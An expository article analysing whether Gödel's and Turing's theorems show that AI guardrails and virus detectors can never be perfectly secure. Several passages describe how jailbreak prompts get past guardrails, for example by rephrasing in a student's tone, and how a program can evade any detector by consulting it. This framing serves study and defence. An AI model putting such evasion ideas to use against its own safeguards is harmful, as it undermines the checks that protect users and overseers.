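# Perfect security against adversarial attacks: the argument from Gödel and Turing and its limits

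## The claim, and what perfect security would mean

On 9 June 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a mathematical proof about the safety rules that companies put around artificial intelligence. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the institute, had published it in May in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*. By his account it shows that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts", meaning that some input will get past whatever rules a developer writes. The proof adapts the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that formal theories of arithmetic leave some true statements without a proof. Vassilev hedged in places, saying that a prompt can "potentially" defeat the defences and that developers "likely" cannot patch a language model once and rely on it for good. The proof does not show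 how to find such a prompt. He advises developers to keep looking for new attacks, keep updating the rules and plan for a quick recovery when an attack succeeds.

The idea predates chatbots. Computer scientists have used Gödel's work, and Alan Turing's 1936 work on questions that no algorithm can settle, to draw similar conclusions about computer viruses, access control, neural networks and the alignment of AI with human intentions. All these arguments go from an exact theorem of logic to a claim about security that is often inexact, because "secure" and "cannot" both have several meanings.

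### Classifiers, language models and guardrails

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sums. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a large set of examples come close to the desired ones. A classifier assigns its input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph and "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A language model takes text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. A chatbot's software writes a reply by repeatedly picking one piece, appending it to the text and running the model again. The text the user types is called the prompt.

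The best-known image example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved each number in a photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. For each number, they chose the direction that increased the error of the image classifier GoogLeNet. Nobody can see the difference, but the classifier's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

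Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the effect as the sum of many tiny changes. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If there are *n* inputs, the weights have average size *m*, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the worst direction, the sum shifts by ε*mn*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so with weights of average size 0.01, a change of 0.007 per number shifts the sum by about 10.5.

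An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a permitted set of changes, so that a model gives a wrong output. A model is robust if no permitted change makes it give a wrong output.

An attacker can also exploit the ambiguity of text. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), the preprint of the paper behind the announcement, gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". The request could come from someone interested in the history of such break-ins, a student of cryptography, or a thief who wants working instructions. A bank's or a chatbot company's policy might allow the first two and prohibit the third, even though the words are the same. A guardrail is a rule, filter or classifier meant to stop an AI system from serving prohibited requests. A guardrail that blocks any sentence about breaking into banks will also refuse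 the person interested in history, while a thief can get past one that accepts an academic tone by writing like a student. A prompt that gets the model to produce what its guardrails should prevent is called a jailbreak.

### What the attacker may do

A system can be secure only relative to a threat model, which states what the attacker may do, what the attacker knows, and what counts as a breach. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that an attacker without limits could alter the network's weights in the computer's memory, which is far outside what a defence against adversarial examples can address. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either trivially false or impossible to test.

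Defenders conventionally follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which comes from nineteenth-century cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They may keep secret only something like an encryption key, which is easy to replace and which the attacker cannot work out from the system's answers.

The freedom to choose the input varies a good deal more. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five degrees of it:

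| Attacker's freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no human can detect | The panda photograph |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a human | An advertisement that triggers a voice assistant |
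| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Disguised malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A prompt to a chatbot |

Prompts belong in the last row because they have no natural bound. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against language models, explains the difference from images. Fooling an image classifier is interesting only if the picture still shows, say, a panda, so researchers limit how much the picture can change. A chatbot should never give out harmful instructions, whatever the user types. The paper also notes that "harmful" has no formal definition, so somebody has to judge what counts as a breach in the threat model. That is awkward for a proof, since a theorem about prohibited prompts needs a definite set of them.

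A system has perfect security under a given threat model if no attack that the threat model allows succeeds. A single successful attack disproves perfect security, however improbable it was or however many resources it took. In the NIST announcement, Vassilev has a lower practical goal, which is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. A system could reach that goal and still have millions of weaknesses that attackers lack the resources to find.

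The definition is lenient in that attacks outside the threat model do not count. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a defence is said to withstand changes up to a straight-line distance of 1.5 from the original image. Someone then fools it under a different measure, by changing each pixel by less than 0.1. This is useful to know and may mean that the defence has little practical value, but the original claim still stands if the new image lies outside the stated distance. Measured attack success rates also depend on the threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing them across threat models.

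### The filter that refuses everything

Suppose a chatbot's filter has one rule, which is to refuse every prompt. An attacker can type anything, at any length and with unlimited computing power, and never get a prohibited answer, because the system gives no answers. If the threat model allows the attacker only to send prompts, this system is perfectly secure. Its one rule is a finite set of guardrails, so the claim "no finite set of guardrails is secure against every adversarial prompt" is false when read literally. Similarly, if an image classifier answers "panda" to every picture, no change to the picture changes the answer.

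Nobody would deploy either one. Rando and colleagues call a model that refuses all requests "safe-but-useless", and conclude that any evaluation of a defence must account for what the model can still do for its users. An impossibility claim must do the same, so it needs the form "no system that does this much useful work is perfectly secure". How much the claim rules out then depends largely on how much work that is.

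If the condition requires only that the system answer some prompts, it can be met. A museum could write two hundred questions with their answers and have its chatbot refuse everything else. The chatbot would be of some use, and no prompt would get a prohibited answer out of it. If the system must instead serve every acceptable prompt and refuse every prohibited one, its filter has to separate the two exactly, and no filter can do that if no algorithm can. Most commercial products fall between these cases, because their owners accept some needless refusals but want few.

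Vassilev defines alignment strictly, as a system's processing acceptable prompts and blocking undesirable ones, and security as its ability to withstand attacks that would force it out of that state. This definition rules out a filter that refuses everything, but it helps the argument only if the proof uses it.

Accuracy is the natural measure of a classifier's usefulness. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust, while those optimised for robustness may lose accuracy. Developers can choose how much of one property to give up for the other, but they would have no such choice if a theorem ruled out every useful system.

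### Three readings of "unattainable"

Even with the threat model and the usefulness condition settled, "perfect security is unattainable" can mean three different things.

The claim can mean that no secure and useful system exists. For every useful system, some allowed attack succeeds, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reported the NIST result this way a day after the announcement. This is the strongest of the three readings and the easiest to refute, since a single secure and useful system would disprove it. NIST's own catalogue, with Vassilev as lead author, had made a more guarded claim a year earlier, that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions".

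On a second reading, secure and useful systems exist, but no general method recognises or proves them all. A verifier is a program that examines a system and tries to prove it secure. It is sound if it never declares an insecure system secure, and complete if it proves every secure system in its class secure. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that never declares anything secure is sound, in much the same way that the filter that refuses everything is secure. The second reading is that no verifier for the class in question is both sound and complete. Engineers can tolerate this to some extent, because they need a proof only for the one system they are building and can choose a design that makes the proof easier.

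Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, notes that observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that an arbitrary system is secure. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one random input in a billion, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A proof, where one is available, covers every input.

On the third reading, secure and useful systems exist and somebody could recognise one, but nobody can find one or has the resources to search for it. Goodfellow and colleagues saw early on that neural networks might be in this position. A large enough network can approximate practically any function, including robust ones, but that does not guarantee that training will find a robust one. In their experiments, a network that reads handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples they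 made with their method. After training on such examples, the figure fell to 17.9%, which is still far from perfect and covers only one method of attack.

Checking whether a classifier is robust can take an impractical amount of computation, even for one image. If an attacker can leave each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image unchanged or move it one step up or down, there are up to 3 to the power of 150,528 images to try, a number with more than 71,000 digits. Because the list is finite, a computer could in principle check every image and determine whether the classifier is robust. No computer will ever finish that way, so a practical verifier needs a method that avoids trying every image.

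Vassilev's remarks in the announcement involve two of the readings. The statement that developers can "never make a claim" of robustness against all prompt attacks is about what anyone can know or prove, so it belongs to the second reading. The statement that some prompt will always potentially be able to get through belongs to the first. The announcement presents the two statements together without distinguishing them, so the difference is easy to miss.

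The two readings conflict if the second rests on undecidability. A question about infinitely many cases is decidable if one algorithm answers it correctly in every case, and undecidable otherwise. If a class of useful systems contained no secure member, a program that always answered "insecure" would be right about all of them, so the question of whether a given system is secure would be decidable. A proof that security is undecidable for a class of systems therefore also proves that the class contains secure ones. It must contain infinitely many, because if there were only finitely many, a program could decide the question by checking each system against a list of them.

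Gödel's and Turing's theorems bear most directly on the second reading. Incompleteness, the existence of statements that a formal theory can neither prove nor refute, is a limit on proof, and undecidability is a limit on general methods. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, groups both under "deduction", separately from trade-offs and from problems that merely take too many resources to solve. It concludes that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. That is not true of every system, since the one-rule filter has a guarantee that anybody can check. A system may also be secure even when no guarantee is possible. An argument from Gödel or Turing that every useful system can be successfully attacked therefore needs a further premise connecting what a theory cannot prove with what an attacker can do. An argument that security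 requires giving something up needs a premise about what must be given up. Each argument from logic to security has to be tested on all three readings separately, because it can hold on one and fail on the other two.

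## What Gödel, Turing, Rice and Chaitin proved

The arguments that apply logic to security rest on four theorems. Turing's, from 1936, is the easiest to prove. Gödel's, from 1931, and Rice's both follow from it in a few lines. Chaitin's gives a numerical limit on what a proof system can prove.

### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten. Others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a positive number until the result is negative, provided its memory never fills up. Nobody can write a tool that takes any program and any input and correctly reports whether the program will stop. The task of writing such a tool is called the halting problem.

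The proof that the halting problem is undecidable assumes that a tool, H, solves it, and derives a contradiction. Given any program p and input x, H always finishes and correctly outputs whether p stops on x or runs forever.

1. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as an input, even to itself. H can therefore answer whether p stops when its input is p's own text.
2. Write a new program, D, that takes a program p, runs H on p with p's own text as the input, and then does the opposite of H's answer. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
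3. Run D on its own text. D now runs H to find out what D does with its own text.
4. If H answers "stops", D loops forever and H was wrong. If H answers "runs forever", D stops and H was wrong again.

H was supposed to be right in every case, so H cannot exist. The existence of H is the only assumption in the construction open to doubt, because anyone who had H could write D in a few lines.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after the diagonal of a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each cell records whether the row's program stops when given the column's text as input, so the diagonal cells record what each program does with its own text. D does the opposite of what each diagonal cell records, so its row differs from every row in the table in at least one place. But D is a program, so its row should be in the table, which is a contradiction.

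Turing put the question slightly differently. *On Computable Numbers* (1936) deals with machines that write out the digits of a number. Turing called a machine circular if it writes only finitely many digits and circle-free otherwise, and he proved that no machine can tell the two kinds apart in every case. The version about stopping is a later simplification, which arguments against perfect virus detectors reuse with a virus in place of D.

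The theorem leaves half of the problem solvable. Running a program will eventually confirm that it stops, if it does, but no amount of waiting will confirm that it runs forever. A program can therefore list all the cases that stop by running every program on every input a few steps at a time. No program can list exactly the cases that run forever, because the halting problem could then be solved by searching both lists until a given case turned up in one. Herley's point about security is asymmetric in the same way, since observation can reveal that a system is insecure but never confirm that it is secure.

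### From programs to proofs

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all specified precisely enough that a program can check whether a given text is a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic is complete.

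To derive this from the halting problem, take a formal system F that can express "program p stops on input x". Suppose that F is complete and proves only true statements of this kind. Then a program H could decide whether p stops on x by going through all possible texts in order of length and checking whether each one is a proof in F of "p stops on x" or of its negation. H would eventually find one of the two proofs because F is complete, and its answer would be correct because F proves only truths. H cannot exist, so F is not complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states more generally that every complete formal theory is decidable.

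Arithmetic can describe programs because whole numbers can encode them. A computer stores a program's text as a long number, and it could store a step-by-step record of the program's run as a longer one. The statement "p stops on x" then becomes "there is a number that encodes a finished run of p on x", and addition and multiplication are enough to express that.

The same idea yields a specific statement that F cannot prove. Suppose a program G takes a program p, searches for a proof in F that p runs forever on its own text, and stops if it finds one. When G is given its own text, it searches for a proof that G runs forever on that text. If F contained such a proof, G would find it and stop. F could then also prove that G stops, by setting out the run step by step, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no such proof and G searches forever. The statement "G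 runs forever on its own text" is then true, but F cannot prove it.

F might still prove the false statement that G stops. Consistency alone does not prevent this, because a system can prove that a run ends without proving that it ends at any particular step. Gödel ruled this out with an extra assumption, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936. In terms of programs, Rosser's improvement amounts to a program that searches for proofs that it stops and proofs that it never stops, then does the opposite of whichever it finds first. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (Fenner, 2007) also starts from facts about programs and sketches short proofs of Gödel's theorem and Rosser's extension.

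Gödel numbered the formulas and proofs of his system and constructed a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the system does not prove it. His proof establishes only that the sentence and the claim that it is unprovable are either both true or both false, and the two need not mean the same thing. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the popular description of the sentence as asserting its own unprovability is easily misleading.

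"Unprovable" here means unprovable in F. Anyone can add the missing statement to F as an axiom, and the enlarged system then proves it in one line. However many axioms are added this way, each new system has an unprovable statement of its own, as long as a program can still recognise the axioms. For example, Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove this. The theorem is still true, and Goodstein's proof uses stronger methods. Likewise, if certain axioms cannot prove a system secure, stronger axioms may still do so.

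Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system with slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires cannot prove its own consistency. Other systems may prove it. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using a principle that Peano arithmetic lacks.

In both theorems, "undecidable" has a different meaning from Turing's. Logicians call a single sentence undecidable in F if F neither proves nor refutes it, whereas in Turing's sense a problem with infinitely many cases is undecidable if no algorithm answers all of them correctly. An argument that confuses the two senses may draw an unproved conclusion from a true theorem.

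### Rice's theorem

Besides whether a program halts, people might want to know whether it ever outputs the word "password". Suppose a checker could answer this second question for every program. Given any program p and input x, we can write a program T that ignores its own input, runs p on x, discards p's output and then outputs "password". T outputs the word if and only if p halts on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

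Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property. This function maps each input to the program's output, or to no output if the program runs forever. A property is non-trivial if the functions of some programs have it and those of others don't, so the theorem covers practically every question about what programs compute.

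For the proof, take any such property and a program L that runs forever on every input. Suppose L lacks the property, and choose a program E that has it. For any program p and input x, let T be a program that first runs p on x and, if that run ends, behaves exactly like E. If p stops on x, T computes the same function as E and has the property. If p runs forever on x, T never outputs anything, so it computes the same function as L and lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If L has the property, the same argument works with a program E that lacks it.

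Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, proves Rice's theorem without writing a program that refers to itself. The proof starts from Diophantine equations, for which only whole-number solutions count. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. For a given equation, Brossard writes two programs that both search for a solution. If they find one, the first goes on to behave like a program with the property and the second like a program without it. If there is no solution, both search forever and compute the same function. A decider for the property would give different answers about the two programs exactly when the equation has a solution. The proof still depends indirectly on the diagonal argument,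 because the known proofs that no algorithm can decide all Diophantine equations encode the running of programs as equations and so rely on the halting problem.

Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, not how it is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint that applies these theorems to AI, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them. The theorem also does not cover questions with a time limit. We can find out whether a program outputs "password" within its first million steps on a given input by running it for a million steps.

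The theorem also rules out only an algorithm that is right about all programs. A company that accepts only programs written in a restricted style may be able to check every one of them. For instance, every program stops if the style forbids loops and all other forms of repetition.

### Complexity that no system can prove

In the early 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a version of incompleteness based on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs x. A string of 2,000,000 zeros has very low complexity because one line of code can print it. A string with no pattern has a complexity of about its own length because any program that prints it has to contain the whole string.

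Nearly all strings are patternless. There are 2^2,000,000 strings of 2,000,000 bits, but fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of 1,000,000 bits or less, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one in 2^999,999 of these strings have a K(x) of 1,000,000 or less. Someone who records 2,000,000 coin tosses can be practically certain of getting a string with a complexity above 1,000,000.

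Proving that K(x) is large is harder. Let F be a sound proof system, meaning that it proves only true statements, and suppose that a program of *m* bits can list everything F proves. Given a number *n*, we can write a program B that goes through F's theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) exceeds *n*", for any x, and then outputs that x.

B consists of the *m*-bit listing program, the number *n* and *c* bits of fixed instructions. Writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* bits, or twice that if B must also mark where the number ends. B is therefore about *m* + 2 log₂ *n* + *c* bits long.

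Suppose F proves "K(x) exceeds *n*" for some x. B then finds such a theorem and outputs its x, so K(x) is at most the length of B. But F is sound, so K(x) is greater than *n*. Both can be true only if *n* is smaller than *m* + 2 log₂ *n* + *c*. When *n* is too large to satisfy this inequality, F does not prove "K(x) exceeds *n*" for any string x.

If *m* is 1,000,000 and *c* is 10,000, B is about 1,010,040 bits long, so F cannot prove that any string has a complexity above 1,010,100. Yet almost all strings of 2,000,000 bits have a complexity above that number. Fewer than one in 2^989,899 of them have a complexity of 1,010,100 or less.

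The exact threshold matters because a system can prove much more just below it. Suppose F has an axiom stating exactly how many programs of up to 900,000 bits eventually stop. That number takes about 900,000 bits to write down, so it fits into a one-million-bit system. A proof in F can then trace these programs until that many have stopped, conclude that the rest never will, and check that none of the outputs is x. F can therefore prove "K(x) exceeds 900,000" for every string x for which it is true.

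Chaitin's theorem clearly illustrates the second reading of "unattainable", on which secure systems exist but no general method proves them all secure. If security were like high complexity, nearly every system would be secure although no available proof would show it, and the lack of proofs would not help an attacker.

### What the theorems assume

| Theorem | What it assumes | What cannot exist |
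|---|---|---|
| Turing (halting) | Programs have unbounded memory; one algorithm must answer for all programs and inputs | An algorithm that always correctly answers whether a program stops |
| Gödel (first incompleteness) | The system is consistent; a program can recognise its axioms; it contains enough arithmetic with both addition and multiplication | A proof or a refutation in the system of every statement in its language |
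| Rice | Programs have unbounded memory; one algorithm must answer for all programs; the property concerns the function computed and is non-trivial | An algorithm that decides the property |
| Chaitin | The system is sound; a program of *m* bits can list its theorems; its language can express "K(x) exceeds *n*" | A proof in the system that K(x) exceeds *n*, for any x, once *n* is somewhat larger than *m* |

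Seven simple axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, called Robinson arithmetic, are enough arithmetic for the first incompleteness theorem. A theory about something else also qualifies if it can express these axioms in its own terms and prove them, as set theory can.

Each theorem fails without its assumptions. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is complete but useless. A system whose axioms are all the true statements of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no program can recognise the axioms, so nobody could check a proof in it.

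The halting problem is decidable for programs with a fixed amount of memory. A program with 20 bits of memory, including its record of where it is in its own code, can be in at most 2^20, or 1,048,576, states. If it receives no new input and is still running after that many steps, it must have been in some state twice. It will then keep repeating the steps it took between those two visits, so it will never stop. The method works for any fixed memory, although a laptop has so many possible states that nobody could wait that long.

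Some theories with too little arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply can still express a good deal. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable. This theory can express that every number is either even or odd, because an even number is some number added to itself. It can also express multiplication by a fixed number, since 3x is x + x + x. But it cannot express the product of two variables, so it cannot encode the runs of arbitrary programs.

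More surprisingly, Alfred Tarski showed in work published in 1948 that the theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication is complete and decidable, as is Euclidean geometry. Gödel's theorem does not apply to this theory, even though the real numbers include all the whole numbers, because no formula in the theory picks out the whole numbers. The equation x² + y² = 3, for example, has infinitely many solutions in real numbers but none in whole numbers. Tarski's algorithm can decide whether any given equation of this kind has a real solution, but Matiyasevich's theorem shows that no algorithm can do the same for whole-number solutions.

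A theory about more numbers can thus be easier to decide, because decidability depends on what the theory's language can express. For a common kind of neural network with fixed weights, robustness reduces to linear arithmetic over the real numbers, which Tarski's result covers.

### Single cases

No single yes-or-no question can be undecidable in Turing's sense, because a program that just prints the right answer decides it. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Now take two more programs, one that prints "stops" and one that prints "runs forever". One of these two gives the correct answer. It may be very hard to know which, but decidability requires only that a correct program exists. The same applies to any finite list of questions. Ten yes-or-no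 questions have 1,024 possible lists of answers, and a program that prints the correct list decides all ten.

Turing's theorem implies that every sound verifier for programs that run forever misses at least one such program. But no such program is missed by every sound verifier. For any program that runs forever, there is a verifier that checks whether its input is the text of that program, answers "runs forever" if it is, and gives no answer otherwise. This verifier is sound, although somebody has to know that the program runs forever before choosing it.

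Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is right about all programs, but it leaves open whether somebody can verify one particular program, however general that program's abilities. Gumbau Mezquita blurs this distinction in a corollary of the theorem: "Evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a Turing-complete system is one that can run any program.) Elsewhere, Gumbau Mezquita correctly allows that a fixed system may be verifiable at a given moment.

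Undecidability therefore cannot prevent a company from finding out whether its own chatbot is secure. Incompleteness might, if the axioms the company relies on don't settle the question, but this has to be shown for that particular chatbot. Gödel's theorem implies only that each suitable formal system leaves some statement unsettled, and that statement may have nothing to do with chatbots.

### Rules that are not formal systems

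The logician Torkel Franzén spent years correcting misuses of Gödel's theorem. His web page *Gödel on the net*, which commented on online claims about the theorem, grew into the book *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). In the book's introduction, quoted in the logicians' mailing list post *Response / critical review of Franzen's Gödel book*, he calls many references to the theorem outside formal logic "rather obviously nonsensical".

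One of Franzén's examples is the claim that, by Gödel's theorem, the Bible is either inconsistent or incomplete. Zach, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, points out in a review of Franzén's book that the Bible is not a formal system of arithmetic. People make the same mistake about laws, constitutions and other sets of rules. A traffic code may well be incomplete in the everyday sense that it fails to cover some situation on the road, but Gödel's theorem does not imply this, because a traffic code does not contain proofs or multiplication.

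According to Franzén, Gödel's theorem applies to a formal system only if the system has an arithmetical component. Some of its statements must be interpretable as statements about the natural numbers, and it must prove some basic principles of addition and multiplication. Even then, the incompleteness that the theorem guarantees is in the arithmetic. An example can be a Diophantine equation that has no solution, although the system cannot prove this. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking both argued from Gödel's theorem that physics can never have a complete theory. Franzén replied that a physical theory could fail to settle whether such an equation has a solution and still describe the physical world completely.

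Zach agrees with the correction but thinks Franzén dismisses some respectable arguments too quickly. For example, Gödel's theorem may help to answer whether a physical theory can be complete, once somebody makes precise what "complete" would mean there. Zach also points to established uses of the theorem in philosophy, such as the debate over David Hilbert's programme for proving mathematics consistent. He thinks the theorem can have consequences outside mathematics if somebody first shows how it applies.

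To apply Gödel's theorem to guardrails, somebody has to specify which statements the guardrails are supposed to prove, what counts as a proof, where the arithmetic comes in, and how an unprovable statement would lead to a successful attack. A filter that either passes or blocks each prompt gives every prompt a verdict, so it is not incomplete in any obvious sense. Its failures are wrong verdicts, and a formal system that proved false statements would be unsound, which is a different defect from incompleteness.

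## How undecidability entered computer security

Before letting a colleague read a file on a shared computer, its owner may want to know whether the colleague could pass that permission on to a stranger. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system of permissions. Other researchers later proved similar results about computer viruses. Engineers still kept building secure systems, and one group eventually proved strong security properties of an entire operating-system kernel.

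### Permissions that simulate a computer

Harrison and his co-authors describe permissions with a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column stands for an object, which can be a file or another subject. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. If Sam creates a file called Data and lets Joe read it, the Data column has "own" in Sam's row and "read" in Joe's.

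A fixed list of commands can change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they all do, carries out a short sequence of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command checks that Sam owns a file and then enters "read" for Joe. Commands contain no loops, and users can run them in any order.

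A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands enters that right into a cell that lacked it. Sam can give away access to his own file, so he would first remove himself and everyone he trusts from the matrix, then ask whether the remaining subjects could spread the right.

Harrison and his co-authors proved that this question is undecidable by building a Turing machine out of permissions. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that can run any program. Its head moves along a tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At every step the machine reads a symbol, writes a new one, changes its internal state and moves one cell left or right.

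1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject has the right "own" over the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. Each symbol becomes a right. If the third cell holds the symbol X, the third subject has the right X over itself.
3. Each state of the machine also becomes a right. The subject at the head's position has the current state as a right over itself.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes one or two commands. Suppose the rule for state q and symbol X is to write Y, change to state p and move left. The command checks that a subject has q and X over itself, deletes both, enters Y in their place and enters p for the subject to its left.
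5. When the head moves past the last subject, a command creates a new one that holds the blank symbol.

At most one command applies at any time, so the users can only carry out the machine's computation step by step. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. Whether a machine reaches its final state is a form of the halting problem, which no algorithm can decide for every machine, so no algorithm can decide safety in general.

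Allowing a separate algorithm for each list of commands does not solve the problem, because a single Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. The commands that simulate this machine form one fixed system, and no algorithm can sort all its starting matrices into safe and unsafe ones. Some of those matrices must therefore be safe, as some cases must be in any undecidable question about security.

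The construction needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. Without commands that create anything, a matrix with 10 subjects, 20 objects and 3 rights has 600 possible entries, each present or absent. It can therefore take at most 2^600 forms, and a program could in principle search them all. Real computers have finite memory, so safety is decidable for them. But Harrison and colleagues showed that, even without creation, deciding safety is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

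### A program that consults the virus detector

Fred Cohen wrote an experimental virus in November 1983 for a security seminar. In each of five trials, it gained full control of a Unix system in under an hour, even though some users knew about the attack. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), first presented in 1984, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly modified.

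Suppose a detector, D, reads the text of any program, always finishes, and correctly classifies the program as "virus" or "not a virus". An attacker can then write a program that runs a copy of D on the program's own text and infects other programs only if D outputs "not a virus". If D outputs "virus", the program does nothing, so D has raised a false alarm. If D outputs "not a virus", the program spreads, so D has missed a virus. This is the diagonal argument from the halting problem, with spreading in place of stopping.

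To write a program that the detector misjudges, the attacker needs the detector's code, which Kerckhoffs' principle assumes he has. Keeping the code secret would make the program harder to write, but the detector would still misjudge it, so the theorem holds whether or not anyone writes the program.

A different detector may judge this program correctly. Cohen remarked that for any particular virus, there is a detector that can catch it. His example virus marks infected files with "1234567" in the first line, so a computer can protect itself by refusing to run files with that mark. The attacker then changes the mark to "123456", and the defender has to update the detector.

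In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), IBM researchers Chess and White showed that Cohen's remark fails if the detector must never raise a false alarm. Their virus, W, has a fixed main part and a subroutine that varies from copy to copy. When W runs, it passes its own text to the subroutine. If the subroutine returns "true", W stops. Otherwise, W makes a copy of itself with a randomly generated program as the new subroutine. In the original, the subroutine always returns "false", so it spreads.

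For any detector C meant to recognise W, one of the possible copies has C itself as its subroutine, so it spreads only if C classifies it as uninfected. If C flags this copy, the copy is harmless, and if C passes it, the copy is a working instance of W, so C is wrong in both cases. Cohen had shown that for every detector there is some virus it misjudges. Chess and White showed that there is a single virus that every detector misjudges in at least one of its forms. They also describe a version that needs no randomness, because it works through all possible subroutines by number.

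W would be easy to catch in practice. A scanner could flag every program that contains W's main part, and its only false alarms would be on copies that are harmless because their subroutine stops them from spreading. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* concedes that no user would object to such alarms, and calls its title deliberately provocative.

### Detectors that toss coins

Cohen's program works because it can compute the detector's answer. The theorem also applies to a detector that makes some of its choices at random, as long as its probability of error on every program is at most some fixed number below one half. This holds even though nobody can predict the detector's coin tosses.

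Suppose a detector, R, tosses coins and, for any program, gives the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3. If R tosses ten coins for a certain program, there are 1,024 possible sequences of tosses, and at least 683 of them lead to the right answer. We can write a detector that runs R once with each sequence and outputs the majority answer. This new detector tosses no coins and is right about every program. Cohen's theorem rules out such a detector, so R cannot exist.

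If R doesn't have a fixed number of tosses, the ordinary detector follows all the sequences in parallel. Whenever R finishes after some sequence of *k* tosses, the detector adds 1/2^*k*, the probability of that sequence, to the total for R's answer. It stops when one total exceeds 1/2. The total for the right answer eventually exceeds 1/2 because it approaches a limit of at least 2/3, while the total for the wrong answer never exceeds 1/3.

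The argument doesn't rule out a detector that is right about most programs and no better than a coin toss on the rest. Also, a hundred coin tosses have about 10^30 possible outcomes, so a virus that had to go through them all before spreading would, in practice, never spread. Random choices can therefore make a real detector harder to evade, although the detection problem remains undecidable.

### Three properties no verifier can combine

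According to Chess and White, any program meant to detect all viruses will miss some infected files, flag some clean ones or fail to return an answer. Likewise, a verifier that accepts any program as input cannot be sound, complete and certain to finish all at once.

A verifier can easily have two of these properties if it gives up soundness or completeness. One that declares every program secure is complete and always finishes, but is useless. A sound verifier can search for a proof until a time limit expires and reject every program it hasn't proved secure, including some secure ones.

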